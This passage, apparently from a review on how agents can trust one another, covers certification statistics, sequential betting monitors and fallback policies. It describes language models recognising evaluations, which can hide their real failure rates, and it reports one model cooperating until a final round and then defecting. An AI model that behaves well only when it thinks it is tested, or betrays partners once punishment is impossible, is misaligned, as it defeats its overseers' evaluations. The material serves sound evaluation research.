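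Predicting the whole board is a severe test because one misplaced unit counts as failure. When units were scored one by one, the trained model got 84.3 out of 100, but predicting that nothing would change got 81.5. The loss was smaller in the second setting, the betting market Polymarket, partly because a trader's own large order can move the price. The same model correctly predicted the direction of the price over the next hour 65.5% of the time with the other traders' orders and 60.2% without them.

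Ni and colleagues also had an agent compare up to ten sets of orders and pick the one with the best predicted result. This helped when the model had the other players' orders. Without them, comparing more options raised the predicted gain but not the real one. The more options an agent compares, the more likely it is that the top option scored highest because of a forecasting error.

The opponents in that experiment were played by a program called DipNet, which always plays the same way in the same position. An agent with a copy of DipNet could have computed its opponents' orders exactly. So a copy can be far more useful than a large collection of records, if the agent can also give it the input the original will receive.

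### Similar results, different reactions

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* that checking whether agents get the same results as people can be misleading. A tester who cannot foresee every situation might settle for such a check. The researchers paired 800 agents running Llama-3.3-70B, with instructions that made them cautious, neutral or bold. Over 60 rounds, both members of each pair chose how far to venture towards a predator for a larger reward, and the game placed them at the midpoint of their choices.

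Cautious and bold agents moved towards each other when paired, as the 764 people in an earlier experiment had. But people reacted much more strongly to their partner. According to the fitted model, a person whose choice was two steps from the partner's would move about 0.7 of a step closer in the next round, and an agent only about 0.15. People also responded to the partner's last move, while Okada and colleagues could detect no such response in the agents. An agent that makes a small concession to get one in return may therefore not get it, even if its counterpart behaves on average like a person who would have reciprocated. The study used only one model, and the instructions about risk may have made its behaviour more rigid.

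### When a model recognises the test

If a copy can tell a test from a real encounter, it may behave differently in the two. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have become much more capable since then. Kovarik, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that testers must allow for systems that understand their situation and reason strategically about it.

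A certificate is weaker evidence if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose the model in the oncoming car would cross out of turn in 5% of real encounters, but recognises 80% of tests and always waits in those. Testers will see it cross in 0.2 × 5% = 1% of runs. In general, if a model behaves perfectly in the share r of tests that it recognises, and testers observe a failure rate of f, the real rate is f/(1 − r). As r approaches 1, testers will see almost no failures, whatever the real rate is. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because that only measures f more precisely.

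A test can also make a model look less safe than it is, because a model that takes the scenario for a harmless exercise might cross recklessly in the test but wait on a real road. If a model recognises a test but doesn't change its behaviour, the result stands. The tester has to find out which of these is true, and can't do so from the failure rate alone. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models don't learn the answers from training data, but a model may still recognise an unfamiliar test as a test.

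### Measuring properties instead of staging dilemmas

Many researchers test language-model agents by having them play the prisoner's dilemma and similar games. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that such experiments can't provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in real settings. The games are too simple for the results to generalise, but in more complex scenarios it is hard to distinguish willingness to cooperate from general reasoning ability. The classic games probably appear in models' training data, and models may detect that they are being tested. An agent may also cooperate only because it is bad at pursuing its own goals, in which case a more competent successor might not cooperate. Tilli supports this last point with research from 2024, so it may apply less to current models.

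Irrelevant details can also affect test results. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played repeated dilemmas in English and Vietnamese. The language did not change the payoffs, but it sometimes affected the agents' strategies as much as the choice of model did.

Tilli proposes studying specific properties of agents instead. Researchers would find out how each property affects the outcome when agents meet, and separately measure how far a given agent has it. They could test one property with many different tasks, which makes it easier to separate from reasoning ability and from the wording of the prompt. At least some of these tasks should also be harder to recognise as tests. Tilli's list, which grew out of a workshop in 2025, has five groups:

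| Group | Example from the list | What it could tell an agent at the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Does the agent prefer to end up better off than others? | Whether the other car might accept a loss to make the agent lose more |
| Modelling itself and others | What does it assume about agents it doesn't know? | Whether it expects the agent to wait |
| Communication and commitments | Does it keep commitments even at a cost? | Whether a promise to wait is worth anything |
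| Norms | Does it tend to follow norms it has identified? | Whether it will respect a right of way |
| Strategy | How easily can others exploit it? | Whether it always gives way to a car that sets off first |

The same property can help some people and harm others. A car that is easy to exploit is convenient for other drivers, but it may not get its passengers home. It also matters whether a test measures what an agent can do or what it tends to do, since an agent that can deceive may rarely do so.

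The main uncertainty, according to Tilli, is how much the results depend on the exact definition of each property. If researchers overlook an important property or define one badly, their earlier findings may become useless. In Vaid's experiments, for example, defining "follows rules" as the share of agents that obey when working alone would have given gpt-5.6-luna a score of 93%. A better definition would state how obedience changes with the number of accepted cheats an agent can see, much as f(m, k) does for sharing a post. But each condition added to a definition multiplies the number of measurements, and nobody knows in advance which conditions matter.

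Tilli therefore still sees a use for simulated dilemmas, as a check on the properties. Researchers would use the measured properties to predict how a group of agents will behave, then run the group and compare the result with the prediction. If the prediction is wrong, a property that matters is missing from the list or badly defined.

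## What a guarantee is worth when its assumption may be false

Suppose a certifier has thoroughly tested the oncoming car's software and concluded that the car fails to wait at most once in a thousand encounters, provided the tests resembled real encounters. The certifier also thinks there is a 5% chance that the tests were unrealistic, perhaps because the software recognised them as tests. The agent at the bridge has to combine these two numbers before it decides whether to cross.

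### Adding the two doubts

Let α be the highest probability of failure that a guarantee allows when its assumption holds, and η the probability that the assumption is false. Then

P(failure) = P(failure if the assumption is true) × (1 − η) + P(failure if it is false) × η.

The guarantee limits the probability of an unwanted outcome to at most α when its assumption holds, but sets no limit when the assumption is false, so the probability could then be 1. If the assumption is false with probability η, the total probability of an unwanted outcome is at most α(1 − η) + η, which is slightly below α + η.

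With α = 0.1% and η = 5%, the bound is about 5.1%. If the certifier makes α ten times smaller, the bound falls only to 5.01%. Lowering η from 5% to 4% instead reduces the bound to 4.1%, an improvement more than eleven times as large. As long as η is above 1%, no value of α can bring the bound below 1%.

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) apply the same formula to estimates of catastrophic risk. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is one in a thousand, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

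Even a mathematical proof, which reduces α to zero, leaves η in place. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its environment. The real system may differ from that description.

Estimating η is hard. Ord and colleagues look at how often similar arguments turn out to be wrong. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so a claim that η is below 0.1% needs a very good reason.

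The bound α + η covers the worst case, in which a false assumption always leads to failure, so it is often too pessimistic. If the car still waited in 90% of encounters where the tests were misleading, the total risk would be 0.001 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.6%, and the agent could cross without exceeding its risk cap. An engineer who can't reduce η may therefore be able to lower the risk by making failure less likely when the assumption is false.

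Most guarantees depend on several assumptions. To rely on attested software, the agent has to assume that the chip's maker is trustworthy, that the software controls the brakes and that the tests were realistic. According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which describes a method for arguing that a system is safe, the doubt about a conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the claims that support it. If the agent has a 2% doubt about each of these three assumptions, its doubt about the conclusion is at most 6%.

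The sum is often far too cautious. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) also describes how each additional uncertain claim lowers the total confidence, so an engineer who lists all the assumptions can end up with a lower figure than one who misses some of them.

### What a small failure probability costs in data

The amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/α as α is reduced. For a finite margin, the conformal prediction rule in the survey by Lindemann and colleagues requires at least 1/α − 1 past cases. The table compares this minimum with the number of independent, failure-free trials needed to support a failure rate below α with 95% confidence.

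| Failure probability α | Past cases for a finite conformal margin | Trials without failure for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 999,999 | About 3 million |

The numbers in the last column are about three times as large because they support a statement about the failure rate itself, while the conformal guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. The certificate for the car at the bridge needed 299 encounters because 0.99ⁿ first falls below 5% at n = 299. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* gives the same figure for pass-fail tests in industry. If the car fails in one encounter, the certifier needs 473 encounters in total to support the same claim.

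Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result for software that runs continuously. If someone starts with no knowledge of a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, they should put the probability that it survives another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t), so it has an even chance of surviving another t₀ hours. To be 99% sure that it will survive the next 1,000 hours, an engineer would need to see it run for 99,000 hours without a failure.

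Good evidence from another source can reduce the amount of testing needed. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) consider an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 2,000 uses. If the expert can't say anything about the remaining 1%, the chance of failure on the next use could be as high as 1.05%. After only 50 uses without a failure, this limit drops to 0.057%, because a system that was much worse than the expert thought would probably have failed by then.

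However, those 50 uses must be representative of real ones, which tests that the software recognises may not be.

### Risks that accumulate

If each encounter carries an independent 1% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure over 100 encounters is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, the agent needs a risk of about 0.01% per encounter, and a conformal margin at that level requires 9,999 past cases.

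Whether η also accumulates depends on why the assumption might be false. If each new car has a separate 5% chance of being unlike the tested ones, the agent will almost certainly meet such a car within 100 encounters. But sometimes the assumption is either true for every encounter or false for every encounter, so η does not accumulate. For example, Rahaman and colleagues mention that social norms can change after an engineer has collected the data, and a new local habit would affect every driver at once.

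In that case, the agent should count η only once. Over 100 encounters, the chance of at least one failure is at most 100α + η, which is 15% for α = 0.001 and η = 0.05. Making α ten times smaller reduces the bound to 6%, so the extra testing is worthwhile over 100 encounters, even though it was nearly useless for one.

The agent has at least an 85% chance of getting through all 100 encounters safely. Applying the 5.1% risk for a single encounter to each of them, as if they were independent, would put that chance at 0.5%, a mistake that Bishop and colleagues warn against.

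### Testing a model of the other agent

An agent that meets the same car repeatedly can check its assumption as it goes, but it needs more than its beliefs over a list of types. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) presents a test for a single model.

The agent uses its model to simulate a series of actions alongside the real ones, then scores both series by how well they fit the model. One scoring method divides an action's probability under the model by the probability of the most likely action. At the bridge, the patient type waits with probability 0.9 and crosses with probability 0.1, so waiting scores 1 and crossing scores 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. A car that waits in 70 of 100 encounters averages about 0.73, while a simulated patient car averages about 0.91.

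To check whether chance could explain such a gap, the agent generates more imaginary series, usually 50, and measures how much they differ. Here the averages of two imaginary patient cars would typically differ by about 0.04, so a gap of 0.18 is strong evidence against the model. The full test can combine several scores, and it fits a flexible curve to the imaginary results because they don't follow a bell curve early in an interaction. It rejects the model if the probability of the result is below a threshold, which was 1% in the experiments.

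Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tried the test on agents whose action probabilities changed randomly over time and didn't depend on what anyone else did. With suitable scores, the test gave the right answer at nearly 100% of time steps, whether the model was correct or not. It was very bad at detecting wrong models when the score compared only the overall frequency of each action, because in the long run all these agents used every action about equally often.

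The test did less well on agents that adapt. It usually accepted correct models but missed many wrong ones. An agent sees only how the other agent responds to its own actions, so it can't detect errors in what the model predicts for actions it hasn't taken. When Albrecht and Ramamoorthy made the agent choose its actions at random, the test found many more of these errors. This is a poor option at the bridge, because the agent would have to cross at random to find out whether the other car stops for it.

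Repeated checking is also a problem, because a 1% threshold limits false alarms only for a single check. An agent that checks after every encounter and drops its model at the first rejection has many chances to drop a correct one. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) compares repeating such tests on growing data to p-hacking, in which researchers keep analysing their data until something looks significant.

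### Betting against the assumption

Gauthier and colleagues avoid this problem with a method based on betting. A gambler starts with one coin and bets against the assumption at odds that are fair if the assumption is true. In that case the gambler can't expect to make money, so a large fortune is evidence that the assumption is false. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if the assumption is true, the chance that the fortune ever reaches 1/α coins is at most α. The agent can therefore check the fortune after every encounter, indefinitely. Statisticians call the fortune an e-value, a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 when the assumption is true.

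Suppose the agent assumes that the other car waits with probability at least 0.9, and the gambler suspects that the true figure is 0.7. Each wait multiplies the gambler's fortune by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, and each crossing multiplies it by 0.3/0.1 = 3. If the car waits with probability 0.9, the expected multiplier is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the alarm sounds when the fortune reaches 100 coins, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% over the whole interaction. If the gambler is right, the average number of encounters before the alarm sounds is between 30 and 37.

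Gauthier and colleagues use bets of this kind to check whether agents are following a known policy. In their simulations, detection time grew with the inverse square of the deviation, so a deviation half as large took about four times as long to detect.

They also have a test for agents that are supposed to be in equilibrium, which doesn't require knowing which equilibrium. After each round, it compares a player's payoff with what another action would have earned against the same actions of the others. In equilibrium, the other action can't be better on average. There is one gambler for each action of each player. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, the gambler's fortune is multiplied each round by 1 − λX, where X is the player's payoff minus the other action's and λ is the size of the bet. If λ = 0.1 and the other action would have earned 0.6 more, the fortune grows by 6%. The alarm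 sounds when any gambler's fortune reaches the total number of gamblers divided by α.

Gauthier and colleagues tried 12 combinations of λ and α in a game with two players and two actions each, and the rate of false alarms stayed below α in all of them. When a player could gain 0.05 per round by switching actions, a gambler with λ = 0.1 took an average of about 775 rounds to raise the alarm at α = 10%, and 911 at α = 5%. The theoretical limit for a gambler who spreads the money over all bet sizes, without knowing how large the gain is, is about 44,000 rounds at α = 5%, but this limit has to cover much less favourable games.

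Another experiment used a version of rock-paper-scissors with 20 players, five of whom played rock 60% of the time. The alarm took 2,025 rounds on average to go off. A less strict rule, which limits the expected share of false accusations instead of the chance of making any, took 1,248. Testing only the ten most suspicious of the 60 possible deviations, chosen using the first 50 rounds, reduced this to 802.

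Most of the alarms in this game flagged the 15 players who had not changed their behaviour. With so many others playing rock, these players could have earned more by switching to paper. An alarm therefore shows that the group is no longer in equilibrium, but not who is responsible. An agent that punished the flagged players would mostly punish those who had not changed their behaviour.

The equilibrium test requires the payoffs that the untried actions would have earned. It also assumes that each round's actions are drawn independently from the same joint strategy, which is not true of agents that are learning about each other.

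### Falling back to a safer policy

After an alarm, the agent can switch to a policy that doesn't depend on the rejected assumption. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest a maximin strategy. A robot among people could instead slow down or widen its predictions, as the quadcopter did when a person behaved unexpectedly.

This can work very well in terms of payoff. Suppose the agent always crosses because it believes the car to be patient, but the car waits only 70% of the time. Each crossing then earns 0.19 less on average than the maximin strategy. If the alarm takes 37 encounters, the agent loses about 7 points relative to maximin, which is less than the loss from one collision. But it also has about 11 collisions in that time. The successful crossings offset most of the collision losses in the total payoff, but they don't undo the harm to passengers.

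False alarms also lower an agent's payoff. At the bridge, an agent that wrongly concludes a patient car is not patient and switches to the maximin strategy receives −0.71 per encounter instead of 1.70. If the switch is permanent, that loss continues for as long as the two keep meeting.

*Learn then Bet* (2026) illustrates this trade-off with a trained monitor that uses betting to decide when to intervene in a language-model agent's work. On programming tasks, the monitor cut the agent's token use by 34% and raised the precision of its output from 18.3% to 21.6%. Its false-positive rate was 13.6%, which may be acceptable for a coding assistant but would be a nuisance in a car that stops in the road after every alarm.

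If the other agent cares about future encounters, the threat of a fallback may be enough to keep it from deviating. Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, study players who agree to randomise in a certain way but see only each other's actions. Each player tests whether the others are complying and punishes them forever if the test raises an alarm. If the players are patient enough, this can sustain nearly any possible payoffs that give everyone at least what they could secure alone.

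Capitaine and colleagues propose two tests. One uses betting and limits the chance of ever punishing an innocent player, but it protects only against players who deviate the same way in every round. The other divides the game into batches and tests each separately. It can handle any pattern of deviation, but it doesn't limit the overall chance of a false punishment. If each batch has a fixed 1% chance of a false alarm, for example, an innocent player would have a 63% chance of being punished within 100 batches.

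In the bridge example, a single running bet is slow to detect an irregular deviation. If the car crosses every time from the start, the gambler reaches 100 coins after five encounters. But if the car first waits 100 times in a row, the gambler's coin shrinks to about a hundred-billionth of its value, and the alarm then goes off only at the 28th crossing. The gambler can shorten this delay by keeping some money back for bets that start later. One way of dividing the coin reduces the number of crossings to about a dozen, which is still far too many.

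### When the alarm comes too late

Any test of this kind can detect a deviation only after it has happened. If the first deviation is catastrophic, detecting it can help only in later encounters, if there are any. A perfect record doesn't solve this problem, because an agent with opposed goals may behave well until bad behaviour serves those goals better.

*M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of tests for language models in social games, describes a prisoner's dilemma between Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-5.1. The game had a known length of ten rounds, and the models could exchange messages before each one. Kimi cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, when GPT-5.1 could no longer retaliate. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent retaliated when its opponent stopped cooperating and forgave it after the opponent made amends, but it also played its selfish best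 response in the final round.

A test of Kimi's actions alone would have found nothing wrong before the tenth round, but there were earlier signs in its written reasoning. AI judges scored the self-interest in that reasoning from 0 to 100, and the score averaged 34 in the first three rounds, 63 in the next six and 94 in the last. Over the same period, the commitments in its messages weakened, although its tone stayed fairly cooperative. This is one episode, which the researchers picked as an illustration, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its decisions. Most agents also won't show their reasoning to a stranger.

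GPT-5.1 could have predicted the defection from the payoffs alone, because it had no way to punish defection after the last round. An agent relying on another's long record of good behaviour should therefore still consider whether the other's incentives are about to change, since the record only shows how the other behaved when it had something to lose.

The agent can also act so that it can survive the other agent's first deviation. It could edge onto the bridge while it still has room to stop, or trust a new partner with small stakes before large ones. Neither precaution fully protects it, because the other agent can wait to deviate until the stakes are high enough. The poker agent avoids this problem by computing the worst case of each strategy before playing it, but few agents on a road can compute their worst case that precisely.

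### How each of the five assumptions fails

| What the agent assumes | What it gets | When this holds | How it fails | Can the agent notice in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the others' choices | A minimum expected payoff | Against any opponent, from the first encounter | The payoffs or the list of possible actions are wrong | Rarely, because an action missing from the list comes without warning |
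| Limits on the others' conduct | No collision, or none that the agent causes | While everyone stays within the limits | Someone brakes too hard or follows a different rule | Sometimes, if it sees the violation and still has room to react |
| Statistical regularity | A region that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability | On average, over cases like the past ones | Conditions change, or the others react to the agent | Only after several errors, so each one has to be survivable |
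| Rational pursuit of known goals | A prediction of what the others will do, or a short list of possibilities | If the agent has their goals and beliefs right | They want something else, make mistakes or play a different equilibrium | In repeated play, perhaps after hundreds of rounds; in a single encounter, no |
| Inspection or binding commitments | Knowledge of the program, or a payment if the other deviates | While that program is in control, or someone enforces the contract | Another program takes over, or nobody makes the other pay | A swapped program, often before acting; an unpaid penalty, only afterwards |

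Because these assumptions fail for different reasons, an agent can greatly reduce its risk by requiring two checks to pass before it acts. Suppose it crosses only if the other car's attested software is certified to wait and the car is too far away to arrive in time. If each check has a 5.1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, there is only a 0.26% chance that both are wrong.

The designers of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain used two protection systems in this way, one based on software and a simpler one in hardware. Bishop and colleagues report that experts could not agree that the software would fail at most once in 10,000 demands. After a review of the whole plant, the regulators accepted a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands for the software, partly because they could rely more on the hardware.

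Errors are seldom fully independent, though. Littlewood and Strigini report that programs written by separate teams fail together more often than independence would predict, partly because the same inputs are difficult for all of them. At the bridge, a faulty sensor could make the agent both misjudge the distance and match the certificate to the wrong car. If such shared causes account for a fifth of each check's 5.1%, the chance that both are wrong is above 1%.
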